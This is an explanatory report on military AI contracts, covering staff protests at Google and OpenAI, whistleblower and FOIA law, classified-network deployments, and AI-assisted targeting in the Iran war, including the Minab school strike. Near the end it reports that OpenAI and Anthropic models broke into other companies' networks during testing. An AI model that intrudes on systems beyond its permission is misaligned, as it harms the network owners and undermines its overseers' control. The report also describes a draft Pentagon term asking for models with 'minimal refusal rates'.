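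*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes the amendment to public backlash rather than to any legal or governance review. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) does not mention a backlash and says the company added the new language to make its principles as clear as possible. But Altman conceded in an internal memo, which he also posted publicly, that the company had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". People familiar with the agreement told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Altman had approached a Pentagon undersecretary about changing it. Companies rarely reopen a contract three days after announcing it, so the backlash very probably caused the amendment.

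It is much less clear that OpenAI's employees caused it. The main staff letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged Google and OpenAI to refuse to let the Pentagon use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, as Anthropic had. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported just over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, which leaves perhaps 60 from OpenAI. The count later rose to nearly 900 across both companies, according to Fortune (2026).

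Customers were reacting at the same time. Removals of the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent in a day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. The timing also counts against the idea that internal pressure alone led to the amendment. Employees questioned Altman at a company-wide meeting on March 3, the day after he published it. A week after the amendment, Fortune reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had left over the controversy.

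The amendment also addressed only half of the letter, since Altman announced no change on autonomous weapons (RANE, 2026). At the meeting he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a particular military action was a good idea. The protest improved the contract's text but gave employees no way to learn whether the Pentagon complies with it.

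Google faced much less of this pressure, although legal experts told Fortune that its terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, was disappointed that Google's deal had not set off a comparable debate. A Google researcher suspected the company hoped people had moved on. If so, the first lab to accept a controversial term takes most of the public anger, and later ones can present the term as normal industry practice.

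### What happens to people who speak

In 2024, Google fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, according to Transformer. A British engineer who handed out leaflets at DeepMind's London offices has since brought a legal claim against the company. He argues that his leaflets and emails to colleagues were whistleblowing, and that Google wrongly treated him as having resigned. Google disputes his account, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

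Until this autumn, former employees who criticized Google also risked having a non-disparagement clause enforced against them. Liguori stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned on October 20. Biddle (2026) published her reasons the next day in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Her employment agreement forbade her to disparage Google for the rest of her life. In early November, after the publicity, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving.

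The main US law protecting military contractors' staff who report wrongdoing is section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code. It forbids contractors and subcontractors from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority or a breach of the law in connection with a Pentagon contract, or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

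The employee must also report to a suitable recipient, which can be a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, law enforcement, a court, an official who manages the contract, or a person inside the company whose job is to investigate misconduct. Reporters do not qualify. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department's inspector general, and may sue the company if the Department does not provide a remedy. Employees cannot waive these rights in an employment agreement. However, Congress wrote the law for contracts and grants, and it is less clear how well the law protects staff whose company holds an other transaction agreement, as the AI labs did in 2025.

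This law does little for the protesters at Google and OpenAI, because most of them objected to a contract that was legal. An "any lawful use" clause narrows the protection further, since a use that appalls the engineers breaches the contract only if it also breaks the law. An engineer with evidence of illegal surveillance would have a protected route to Congress, but one who thinks Gemini makes too many mistakes to help choose targets might have to argue that using it this way is a substantial danger to public safety, and that argument could fail.

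Classification makes every step harder. Giving classified material to a reporter can be a crime, whatever it reveals. The employee has to find a recipient with the right clearance, and probably cannot ask a colleague or a private lawyer for advice without checking their clearance too. The employee also needs a clearance to keep the job, and judges have been very reluctant to second-guess decisions to withdraw one since the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

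Section 4701 also excludes disclosures by intelligence agencies' contractors about those agencies' activities. This is a large gap for military AI, because one of those agencies, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, took over much of Maven in 2023. A separate law has prohibited reprisals against intelligence contractors' staff since 2018, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch and does not let staff sue.

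### The union drive in London

DeepMind's London staff are trying to replace petitions with a formal right to bargain. In spring 2026, Communication Workers Union members there voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition. According to Middle East Eye, their demands include an independent ethics body, the return of the weapons pledge, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. The talks did not satisfy the organizers, and on November 12 two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

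The organizers have some bargaining power. The researchers' skills are hard to replace, and employees told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it worries about attrition. But winning the ballot might not get the organizers what they want. Management argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law on compulsory recognition does limit required bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, so a union could negotiate over military contracts only if Google agreed. A union could still make its members harder to punish, and it would cover Gemini researchers, who are among the few people able to explain what the model gets wrong.

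### Whom do the protesters speak for?

Critics of staff activism object that voters choose the government that decides how to defend the country, and that a few hundred engineers in California and London have no mandate to overrule it. Even 1,000 signatures come to well under 1 percent of Google's workforce. Only people who had already joined a union took part in the 98 percent vote at DeepMind, and Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionize. Opinion at OpenAI was divided too. CNN reported that some employees there were annoyed that outsiders praised Anthropic when it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years.

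Employees are unelected, and those who protest may not represent their colleagues. This is a strong objection to giving staff a veto, but a weaker one to letting them object in public. The executives who signed the contracts weren't elected either, and neither were the managers who told Google's staff the company wouldn't sign. Inspectors general and reporters are also unelected, but they are useful because they tell voters and their representatives things the government would not volunteer. Employees can do the same. A ballot of the whole London office would measure staff opinion better than any petition, and the unions themselves are asking for one.

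The other common objection is that a successful protest hands the work to a worse company. Altman made this argument to his employees. He expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." Two cases partly support him. After Google left Maven, Palantir became the main supplier of the project's successor. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a deal within hours.

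However, any supplier can make this argument about any contract, and Altman made it while defending a sale. Switching suppliers is also difficult for the military. The Washington Post, as cited by Tillipman, reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. OpenAI, which stepped in for Anthropic, also faced scrutiny and had to rewrite its surveillance terms within days.

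The same worry applies to individuals, because an engineer who resigns in protest leaves the decisions to colleagues with fewer scruples. Liguori thought there was value in fighting from the inside and stayed for more than a year after she began objecting. Turner counters that the employees who stayed and argued showed no sign of influencing the decisions, since the contract contained no binding concession to them. Both became more useful to outsiders after they left, and much of what the public knows about how Google handled its staff's objections comes from what they have said since.

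## What can the public learn about a military AI contract?

People without contacts inside a company or the Pentagon can study a military AI contract mainly through announcements, award databases, FOIA requests and the company's financial filings. The prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed in 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are a good test of these sources, because the companies announced them and The Intercept later sued for the paperwork.

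### What the companies and the Pentagon announced

The Pentagon named all four companies on July 14, 2025. It wanted them to help develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025). Agentic AI is software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The companies added a few details. Anthropic disclosed a two-year prototype OTA with a $200 million ceiling. A Google executive also gave the ceiling (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). xAI announced its award along with a new division for selling to the government (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

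OpenAI had announced its agreement a month earlier, writing mostly about administrative work such as helping service members get health care. It also mentioned that Pennsylvania state employees in a separate pilot had saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. The Pentagon's notice, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (Department of Defense, 2025), describes the same agreement as covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Anyone who read only OpenAI's announcement could have concluded that the agreement covered only administrative work.

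DefenseScoop learned little when it asked whether the Pentagon had vetted the models before the awards, as it reports in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. A defense official sent a statement about "risk management practices" and declined to answer follow-up questions. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that it tests its models rigorously and does not share their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Jack Shanahan, Maven's former director, thought the official had missed an easy chance to explain how the Pentagon would test the models. He said that when he ran the Pentagon's AI center, he felt "I owe it to people to talk about this."

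Senator Elizabeth Warren had to write to the Pentagon to ask for xAI's full scope of work and how its contract differed from the other three, according to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from her office.

### What the award records show

The Pentagon publishes a daily list of its larger contracts. Each notice gives the agreement number, the contract type and, most usefully, the money committed at signing. For each company, that was $1,999,998, about 1 percent of the $200 million reported in the headlines.

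The notices can also mislead. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco firm called AIQ Phase LLC. The AIQ Phase award is very probably xAI's, since the four agreements have consecutive numbers and the same value, and the Pentagon named xAI as the fourth company that day. But a person searching for xAI would have found nothing in the notices or in HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, the page for the AIQ Phase award on a commercial site that republishes federal award data.

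HigherGov's page for OpenAI's agreement, *HQ08832590012*, lists a potential value of $1,999,999. An amendment had added one dollar and a year to the agreement. The record gives Las Vegas as the place of work, while the Pentagon's notice gives the Washington area. Officials last changed the record on March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, and it shows no extra money for that work. The public cannot tell whether the Pentagon paid for the work under another agreement or the figures lag because of the Pentagon's 90-day reporting delay.

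OpenAI also received a larger award that almost nobody noticed. The journalist Jack Poulson (Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*) found that the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command had awarded the company $3.5 million. The only earlier discussion he could find was a LinkedIn post by a firm that analyzes government purchases. HigherGov dates the award to October 2025 and reproduces the government's whole description of the work, "AI PLATFORM TRAINING". The service code on the record suggests this means courses for staff rather than training a model.

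The award was active in March 2026, when OpenAI ruled out use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA. The award does not contradict that promise, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. But the same officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, so people judging the promise would have wanted to know about the award.

The government's main spending website, USAspending.gov, leaves out many OTAs. GAO's Jeff Arkin told a Senate committee that $77.5 billion in Pentagon OTAs from fiscal 2021 through 2025 were missing from the site, though the Pentagon had reported them to another federal site, SAM.gov (Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*). The law behind USAspending.gov neither includes nor excludes OTAs. The White House budget office told GAO that it advises agencies to report them according to the kind of funding they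 most resemble, while the Treasury, which runs the site, thinks agencies should not report them. GAO has suggested that Congress change the law to settle the matter.

The missing agreements are mostly still public, but they are harder to find. Poulson reports that the older procurement database, which anyone could search anonymously, began redirecting visitors to SAM.gov in February 2026, and that viewing the Cyber Command award there requires an account. In 2021 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up procedures for a public, searchable database of individual OTAs, but let the defense secretary exclude any of them on national security grounds.

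Award records also do not show where the military uses AI. Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the public federal inventory does not cover the Pentagon.

### What the lawsuit added

The Intercept sued under FOIA with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, came out in September 2026, 14 months after the July 2025 announcement. The Pentagon had originally estimated in its notices that the work would be finished by July 2026.

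The papers describe a much closer relationship than the announcements suggested. All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to exchange information. The Pentagon could brief the companies on "operational missions and threats" and on its plans for adopting AI, and the companies would comment on its AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would join officers in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations. The companies would also advise the Pentagon on the risks of their own products.

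OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27, 2026, covers classified networks and lets the company send engineers to work alongside military staff. These engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations in each region. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, said this appeared to be the first time anyone had spelled out the extent of the collaboration.

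Readers could learn much less from the release about limits and supervision. As the projects grew, the Pentagon added items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment.

The heading could refer to OpenAI's power to check how the military uses its models, which the company had described publicly. It could equally refer to the military's control over the system, or to both. The Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this does not show that those companies accepted weaker oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements.

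### A contract or a draft?

One of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, sets out terms that OpenAI and the Pentagon say they never agreed to. It would have OpenAI supply "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" (The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026)). The public version of ChatGPT refuses, for example, to rank targets for drone strikes, but the document does not specify which requests the military wanted the model to accept.

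A separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the released version was an earlier draft, and that the company rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

The government changed its account of whether the document was the signed contract. The Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked reporters to disregard that answer. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A Pentagon official suggested there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

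Both denials are firm, and agencies do sometimes release the wrong documents. But the FOIA request asked only for final documents, no page was marked as a draft, and neither side has explained the February 6 signature. The Pentagon's spokesperson also worded his denial narrowly, saying that the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI, so it could have appeared in an earlier one. The obvious place to check is the February 27 amendment, which has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text under it.

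Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the paper is good evidence of what the military wanted. If the government's latest account is right, the public learned this only because somebody released the wrong file.

### Why so much is blacked out

FOIA requires officials to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so requesters receive pages with black bars instead of an outright refusal. Sometimes the bars cover nearly everything. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than a hundred thousand dollars, would not tell reporters the purpose of the research, and released page after page that was completely blacked out. A requester who sues can make the government justify its deletions to a judge, but few people have the money or patience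 to do so.

The first exemption covers information that officials have properly classified under a presidential order. Judges can review the decision but usually defer to the agency. Another exemption covers information that other laws protect, and it can apply to unclassified papers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Exemption 3 Statutes* (2017) includes a law on unclassified technical data with a military or space application.

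**Business secrets.** Another exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from an outside party. Courts in Washington, D.C. define trade secrets narrowly, as information about the "productive process" itself, according to a Department of Justice guide. Confidential commercial information is a much wider category, and the Supreme Court widened it further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

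That case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store took in from the food stamp program. Under a test that lower courts had used since 1974, the government generally had to show that releasing such figures would probably cause the stores substantial competitive harm in order to withhold them. The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy.

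The change makes it easy to withhold the figures that an outsider most needs to judge an AI system. If the company in the drone-video example had given the Army its vehicle classifier's error rates, the government would have had to explain under the old test how publishing them would help a rival. Under the new test, it can point out that the company never publishes its error rates and that the Army promised to keep them private.

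The exemption does not cover information the government generated itself, so an Army tester's own error count should fall outside it unless the count would reveal something the company supplied. Congress also amended FOIA in 2016 to bar agencies from withholding a record unless they reasonably foresee that releasing it would cause harm. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2022 that, for business information, this means harm to the company's commercial interests. The ruling partly restores the requirement to show harm that the Supreme Court had removed.

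**Papers submitted for an OTA.** Section 4021 of Title 10 of the US Code, *Research projects*, exempts proposals and their supporting documents from FOIA for five years after the Pentagon receives them. The same exemption covers business plans and technical information that a company submitted in confidence. The Pentagon can therefore withhold what the four labs submitted in 2025 until 2030. The 2016 harm requirement does not apply, because Congress excluded records that other laws protect.

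This protection covers what a company submitted to win an agreement, so it does not by itself hide the signed agreement. Under a similar rule for ordinary contracts, which the Department of Justice has explained, agencies may not release a competitive proposal under FOIA unless the contract incorporates it. That ban has no five-year limit. In this respect, an OTA is no more secret than a standard contract, and it may be less secret after five years.

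FOIA covers only records that an agency has. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that a private organization's data do not become agency records just because the government paid for the work. If an integrator signs a subcontract with a model supplier and the Pentagon never gets a copy, the public cannot obtain it through FOIA.

Prime contractors are supposed to report many of their subcontracts for publication, but the data are poor. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of the larger awards in two federal small-business research programs involve a subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 percent of the awards it reviewed had any such information on USAspending.gov. Arkin described one record valued at $1 quintillion. In Poulson's account, a security researcher planted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI in the official databases to demonstrate a weakness, and they were still there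 when he wrote. The database page for OpenAI's prototype agreement lists no subcontracts, but readers cannot tell from this whether any exist.

### What companies publish without a request

Companies sometimes publish parts of a contract because they need public support, as OpenAI did with its surveillance terms, and outsiders can then criticize the wording. Brad Carson, an Army undersecretary under President Obama and co-founder of a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept (2026), "I'm not confident in the language at all." But a company that chooses which clauses to publish will naturally choose the ones that make it look good. The public learned about OpenAI's engineers at combatant commands through the lawsuit.

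Securities filings are more reliable in one respect, because investors can sue over false statements in them. Palantir's annual reports separate government revenue from commercial revenue, so readers can see how much the company depends on the government. The reports are of little use for finding out what a particular command does with the Maven Smart System, and Palantir warns in them that secrecy rules limit what it can tell investors about classified programs.

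Companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and a contract can be important to the public but too small to matter to investors. Poulson, citing the Financial Times, puts Anthropic's projected yearly revenue at $19 billion in March 2026. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed to the company in July 2025 is about 0.01 percent of that. Anthropic made a securities filing in 2026, but disclosure rules give it little reason to describe an agreement of that size. It is more likely to have to disclose a dispute with the Pentagon that threatens its other business.

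Shareholders can also seek information by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, and the board normally publishes a reply. In 2022, Microsoft shareholders voted on a request for an independent report on the company's development of products for the military. The board opposed the request, and it failed. Such replies give a company's general position and rarely disclose contract terms. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the two founders hold a majority of the votes, so no proposal can pass without their support.

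### Which secrecy comes from the companies

The table sets each gap in the public record beside what would probably happen if the military's own engineers had built the same system.

| What the public cannot see | Why | If the military had built the system itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the military uses a model on classified networks | Classification | Still secret |
| Unclassified technical data with a military use | A separate secrecy law | Still secret |
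| Error rates or prices that the company supplied | Business-secrets exemption | The exemption would not apply, though others might |
| The company's proposal | Five-year shield for OTAs, or the rule for ordinary contracts | No proposal, but officials can withhold papers that record their own deliberations for up to 25 years |
| Who the subcontractors are | Poor reporting, and agreements that the government may not hold | Nothing to hide unless the engineers brought in contractors |

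The fourth row shows why it is easy to overstate the companies' role in secrecy. A military team would not write a proposal, but it would write planning papers, which FOIA lets officials withhold for much longer than five years.

Buying from a company also creates public records that an internal project does not. The Pentagon's daily notice, the agreement number and the amount committed all exist because money went to an outside firm. If the Army assigned twenty of its own programmers to a similar prototype, their salaries would be included in the personnel budget without identifying the project. Reporters could still use FOIA, but they would first need to know the project existed, and they might then have to sue, as the American Civil Liberties Union did for records on the NSA's own use of AI and its effect on Americans' rights (ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024)).

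Companies therefore add most clearly to secrecy about the information outsiders need to judge a system, especially its technical performance and which firms supply its parts. This loss is serious because contract records mostly help people discover that a system exists.

Military and corporate secrecy often cover the same parts of a contract. The government cited both when it blacked out the descriptions of what the four labs had to deliver. Even if OpenAI and the others waived all confidentiality claims, officials could still withhold any descriptions they had properly classified.

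## Does secrecy spread when commercial AI moves onto classified networks?

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Using AI on these networks hides the military's questions, the AI's answers and how often those answers are wrong, sometimes even from the company that made the AI. The products themselves are not secret, since anyone can still use ChatGPT or Gemini.

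### What the Pentagon announced

The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems into "impact levels" by how sensitive their data are. Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Secret is the US classification level between confidential and top secret. Impact Level 7 is "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

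The War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the agreements' purpose as "lawful operational use" in warfighting, intelligence and office work. It also reports that in five months, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents.

However, DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) explains that GenAI.mil handles only unclassified information, so the figures don't measure use on secret networks. Tens of millions of prompts from 1.3 million people also works out to only about 15 to 75 each over five months, so many users may have tried the platform only a few times.

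The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available on the classified networks or how much, if anything, it was paying. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details. DefenseScoop asked for more information but got no reply, and it could not establish which companies already had permission to run their products on these networks.

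It is also hard to tell how much was new. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had already announced, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. AP learned that at least one of the eight agreements calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. AP did not name the company, and its source was not authorized to discuss the agreement. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office criticizes how little the Department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

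### From a public chatbot to a secret network

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks an AI model to summarize forty reports about a building, and the summary leaves out one report's mention that a clinic moved in three years ago.

If the reports were unclassified and the analyst used a public chatbot, the prompt and the answer would pass through the company's servers, and its staff might be able to read them. The analyst could also post a screenshot, and a researcher who saw it could assemble similar sets of reports and measure how often the model omits such a line.

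Far fewer people can see prompts and answers on a secret network. Under US classification rules, a new document that repeats or summarizes secret information is itself secret, so only people who have a clearance and need the information for their work may read it. Those people might not include anyone at the company that supplied the AI. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

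Anthropic had a good reason to emphasize this. The government had labeled it a supply-chain risk, partly on the theory that it might interfere with military systems, and Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that the company was trying to refute that. The more convincing its defense was, the less anyone could count on Anthropic to notice misuse. OpenAI, whose models run only in the cloud, claims it can see more. What a supplier can see therefore depends on how it delivers the model and on what terms, as well as on classification.

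Reporting the failure also becomes harder. The analyst can tell a supervisor or a company engineer with the right clearance. But most of the people who train the model probably have no clearance, so the engineer could give them only an unclassified description, such as "it misses single lines in long sets of documents". That is useful, but it omits the example that would let them reproduce the error. An analyst who does not spot the missing line has nothing to report, and no members of the public are running into the same fault and discussing it.

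Outside researchers can still test the public version for this kind of omission. If the military runs the same model, these tests would probably reveal its weakness too. But researchers cannot test the model on the analyst's reports, or with the instructions and software used on the classified network. The military's model may also differ from the public one. The draft contract terms asking OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" suggest that the Pentagon at least considered having a different version. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, which researchers can download and study, but the military can retrain its own copy.

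The company's cleared staff may know exactly what went wrong, but they can say very little about it. Even the chief executive has no automatic right to hear what they have learned. They sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government that does not expire when they change jobs. A Google engineer who resigns may escape the company's rules on criticism but must still keep the government's secrets. The engineer can still go to an inspector general or to Congress.

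### What is on the record about AI in the Iran war

Officials have openly said that AI helped with the US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, said in a video on March 11 that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. The next day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained how the Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture. The system helps an officer pick a target, the unit best placed to strike it and the weapon to use.

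*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports both statements. Stanley made his at a conference run by Palantir, where the company was promoting its products, and he described what the system does well. Still, this is a point in favor of commercial suppliers, because one of the more detailed official descriptions of Maven in wartime was given there.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators on April 30 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026).

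Those statements could be true whether human review was very careful or almost absent. Giving each of the first day's 1,000 targets ten minutes of a person's attention would take about 167 hours, which seven people working around the clock could manage in a day. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets long before the war. To judge Hegseth's assurance, an outsider would need to know how many people checked the targets, for how long and with what information. None of the three officials gave these details in the remarks that reporters quoted.

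The specific claims about Claude's role come from the press. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification", intelligence assessments and simulating battles. The Washington Post, as cited by the Washington Examiner, reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations. These reports fit with what was already public. According to Scientific American, Claude had been available since late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for secret information.

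### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

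The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The closest it has come to an official admission is Cooper's testimony, reported by Bloomberg and repeated in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The military opened a formal inquiry into the Iran school strike in March, led by a general from outside the chain of command involved, according to Lawfare. The findings reached Central Command in April, but an official told reporters that the failures went back years and needed further examination, according to Egypt Independent. In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published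 the findings or announced a release date.

Almost everything known about the cause of the deadly strike on an Iranian school comes from people who spoke anonymously. They largely agree that US records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it had long been a school. They disagree about the role of AI. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the same case in more detail. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to compare old images with recent ones to notice, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

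Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, attributed a larger role to Maven. They said Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

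These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Maven could have turned an old record into a recommendation that reached people who saw no reason to doubt it. Whether that counts as human or AI error depends on how one divides the blame. It would be more useful to know whether the officers would have caught the mistake if they had worked more slowly and without a ranked list, which the unpublished inquiry may show.

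### What the companies knew

In June, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said of Claude's role, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision, and that its use of Claude therefore had not violated the company's policies.

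The Next Web pointed out that both positions are hard to hold together, because someone who does not know how the military used the model cannot know that it followed the principle. But Amodei did say "I think", and he may have been relying on Maven's normal process, in which a person approves each strike. Hegseth said much the same about AI in general, and the retired general David Petraeus has since said it about Minab. However, a person can make the final decision without checking much. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the people at Central Command had the final say and still relied too heavily on the software.

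Anthropic is an unusually revealing case because it cared enough about this subject to fight the government in court over its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Before the dispute, its model was the only one from a frontier AI company working on the Pentagon's classified networks. Yet more than three months after the strike, its chief executive could not tell the public whether Claude had helped put a school on a target list. He may also have been unable or unwilling to repeat whatever Anthropic's cleared staff knew, but he described the problem as a lack of access.

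Palantir, by contrast, worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official databases. An integrator with cleared staff can therefore learn enough about a failure to help fix it. This is a limited form of oversight, although Palantir sells the system and has little reason to publicize its faults. A model supplier further from the users may not learn enough to help.

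### Would a government-built system be any less secret?

One objection is that the military would have been just as secretive about software it had written itself. The strike supports this objection, because the outdated record was in the military's own intelligence databases, which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees, and outsiders could not have known about the mistake until after the missiles landed. According to The Decoder, the military had also missed a note saying that the site was a school. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike alongside two that happened before the Pentagon used commercial chatbots, the 2015 bombing of a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 drone strike there that killed ten civilians.

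A famous supplier may have brought some extra scrutiny. Journalists could question Amodei because he gives interviews and runs a company that sells to the public. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about its databases, a spokesperson spoke generally about its analysts' thoroughness and did not directly address the flaws. Amodei's answer at least showed how little the supplier could see.

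It also helps that anyone can study the public versions of commercial models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that this made her doubt whether the labs should be advising the Pentagon on AI risks. If the Pentagon had built a similar model that existed only on a secret network, it might have had the same faults without outsiders hearing of them, and critics could not have made this argument.

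But the public version would have been little help with Minab. If the reporting is correct, the decisive problems were an old database entry, the way Maven turned it into a recommendation, and the confidence that staff placed in the result. Researchers could have tested Claude for years without finding any of these, because public testing is much better at revealing a model's typical errors than at revealing how a particular headquarters will use it.

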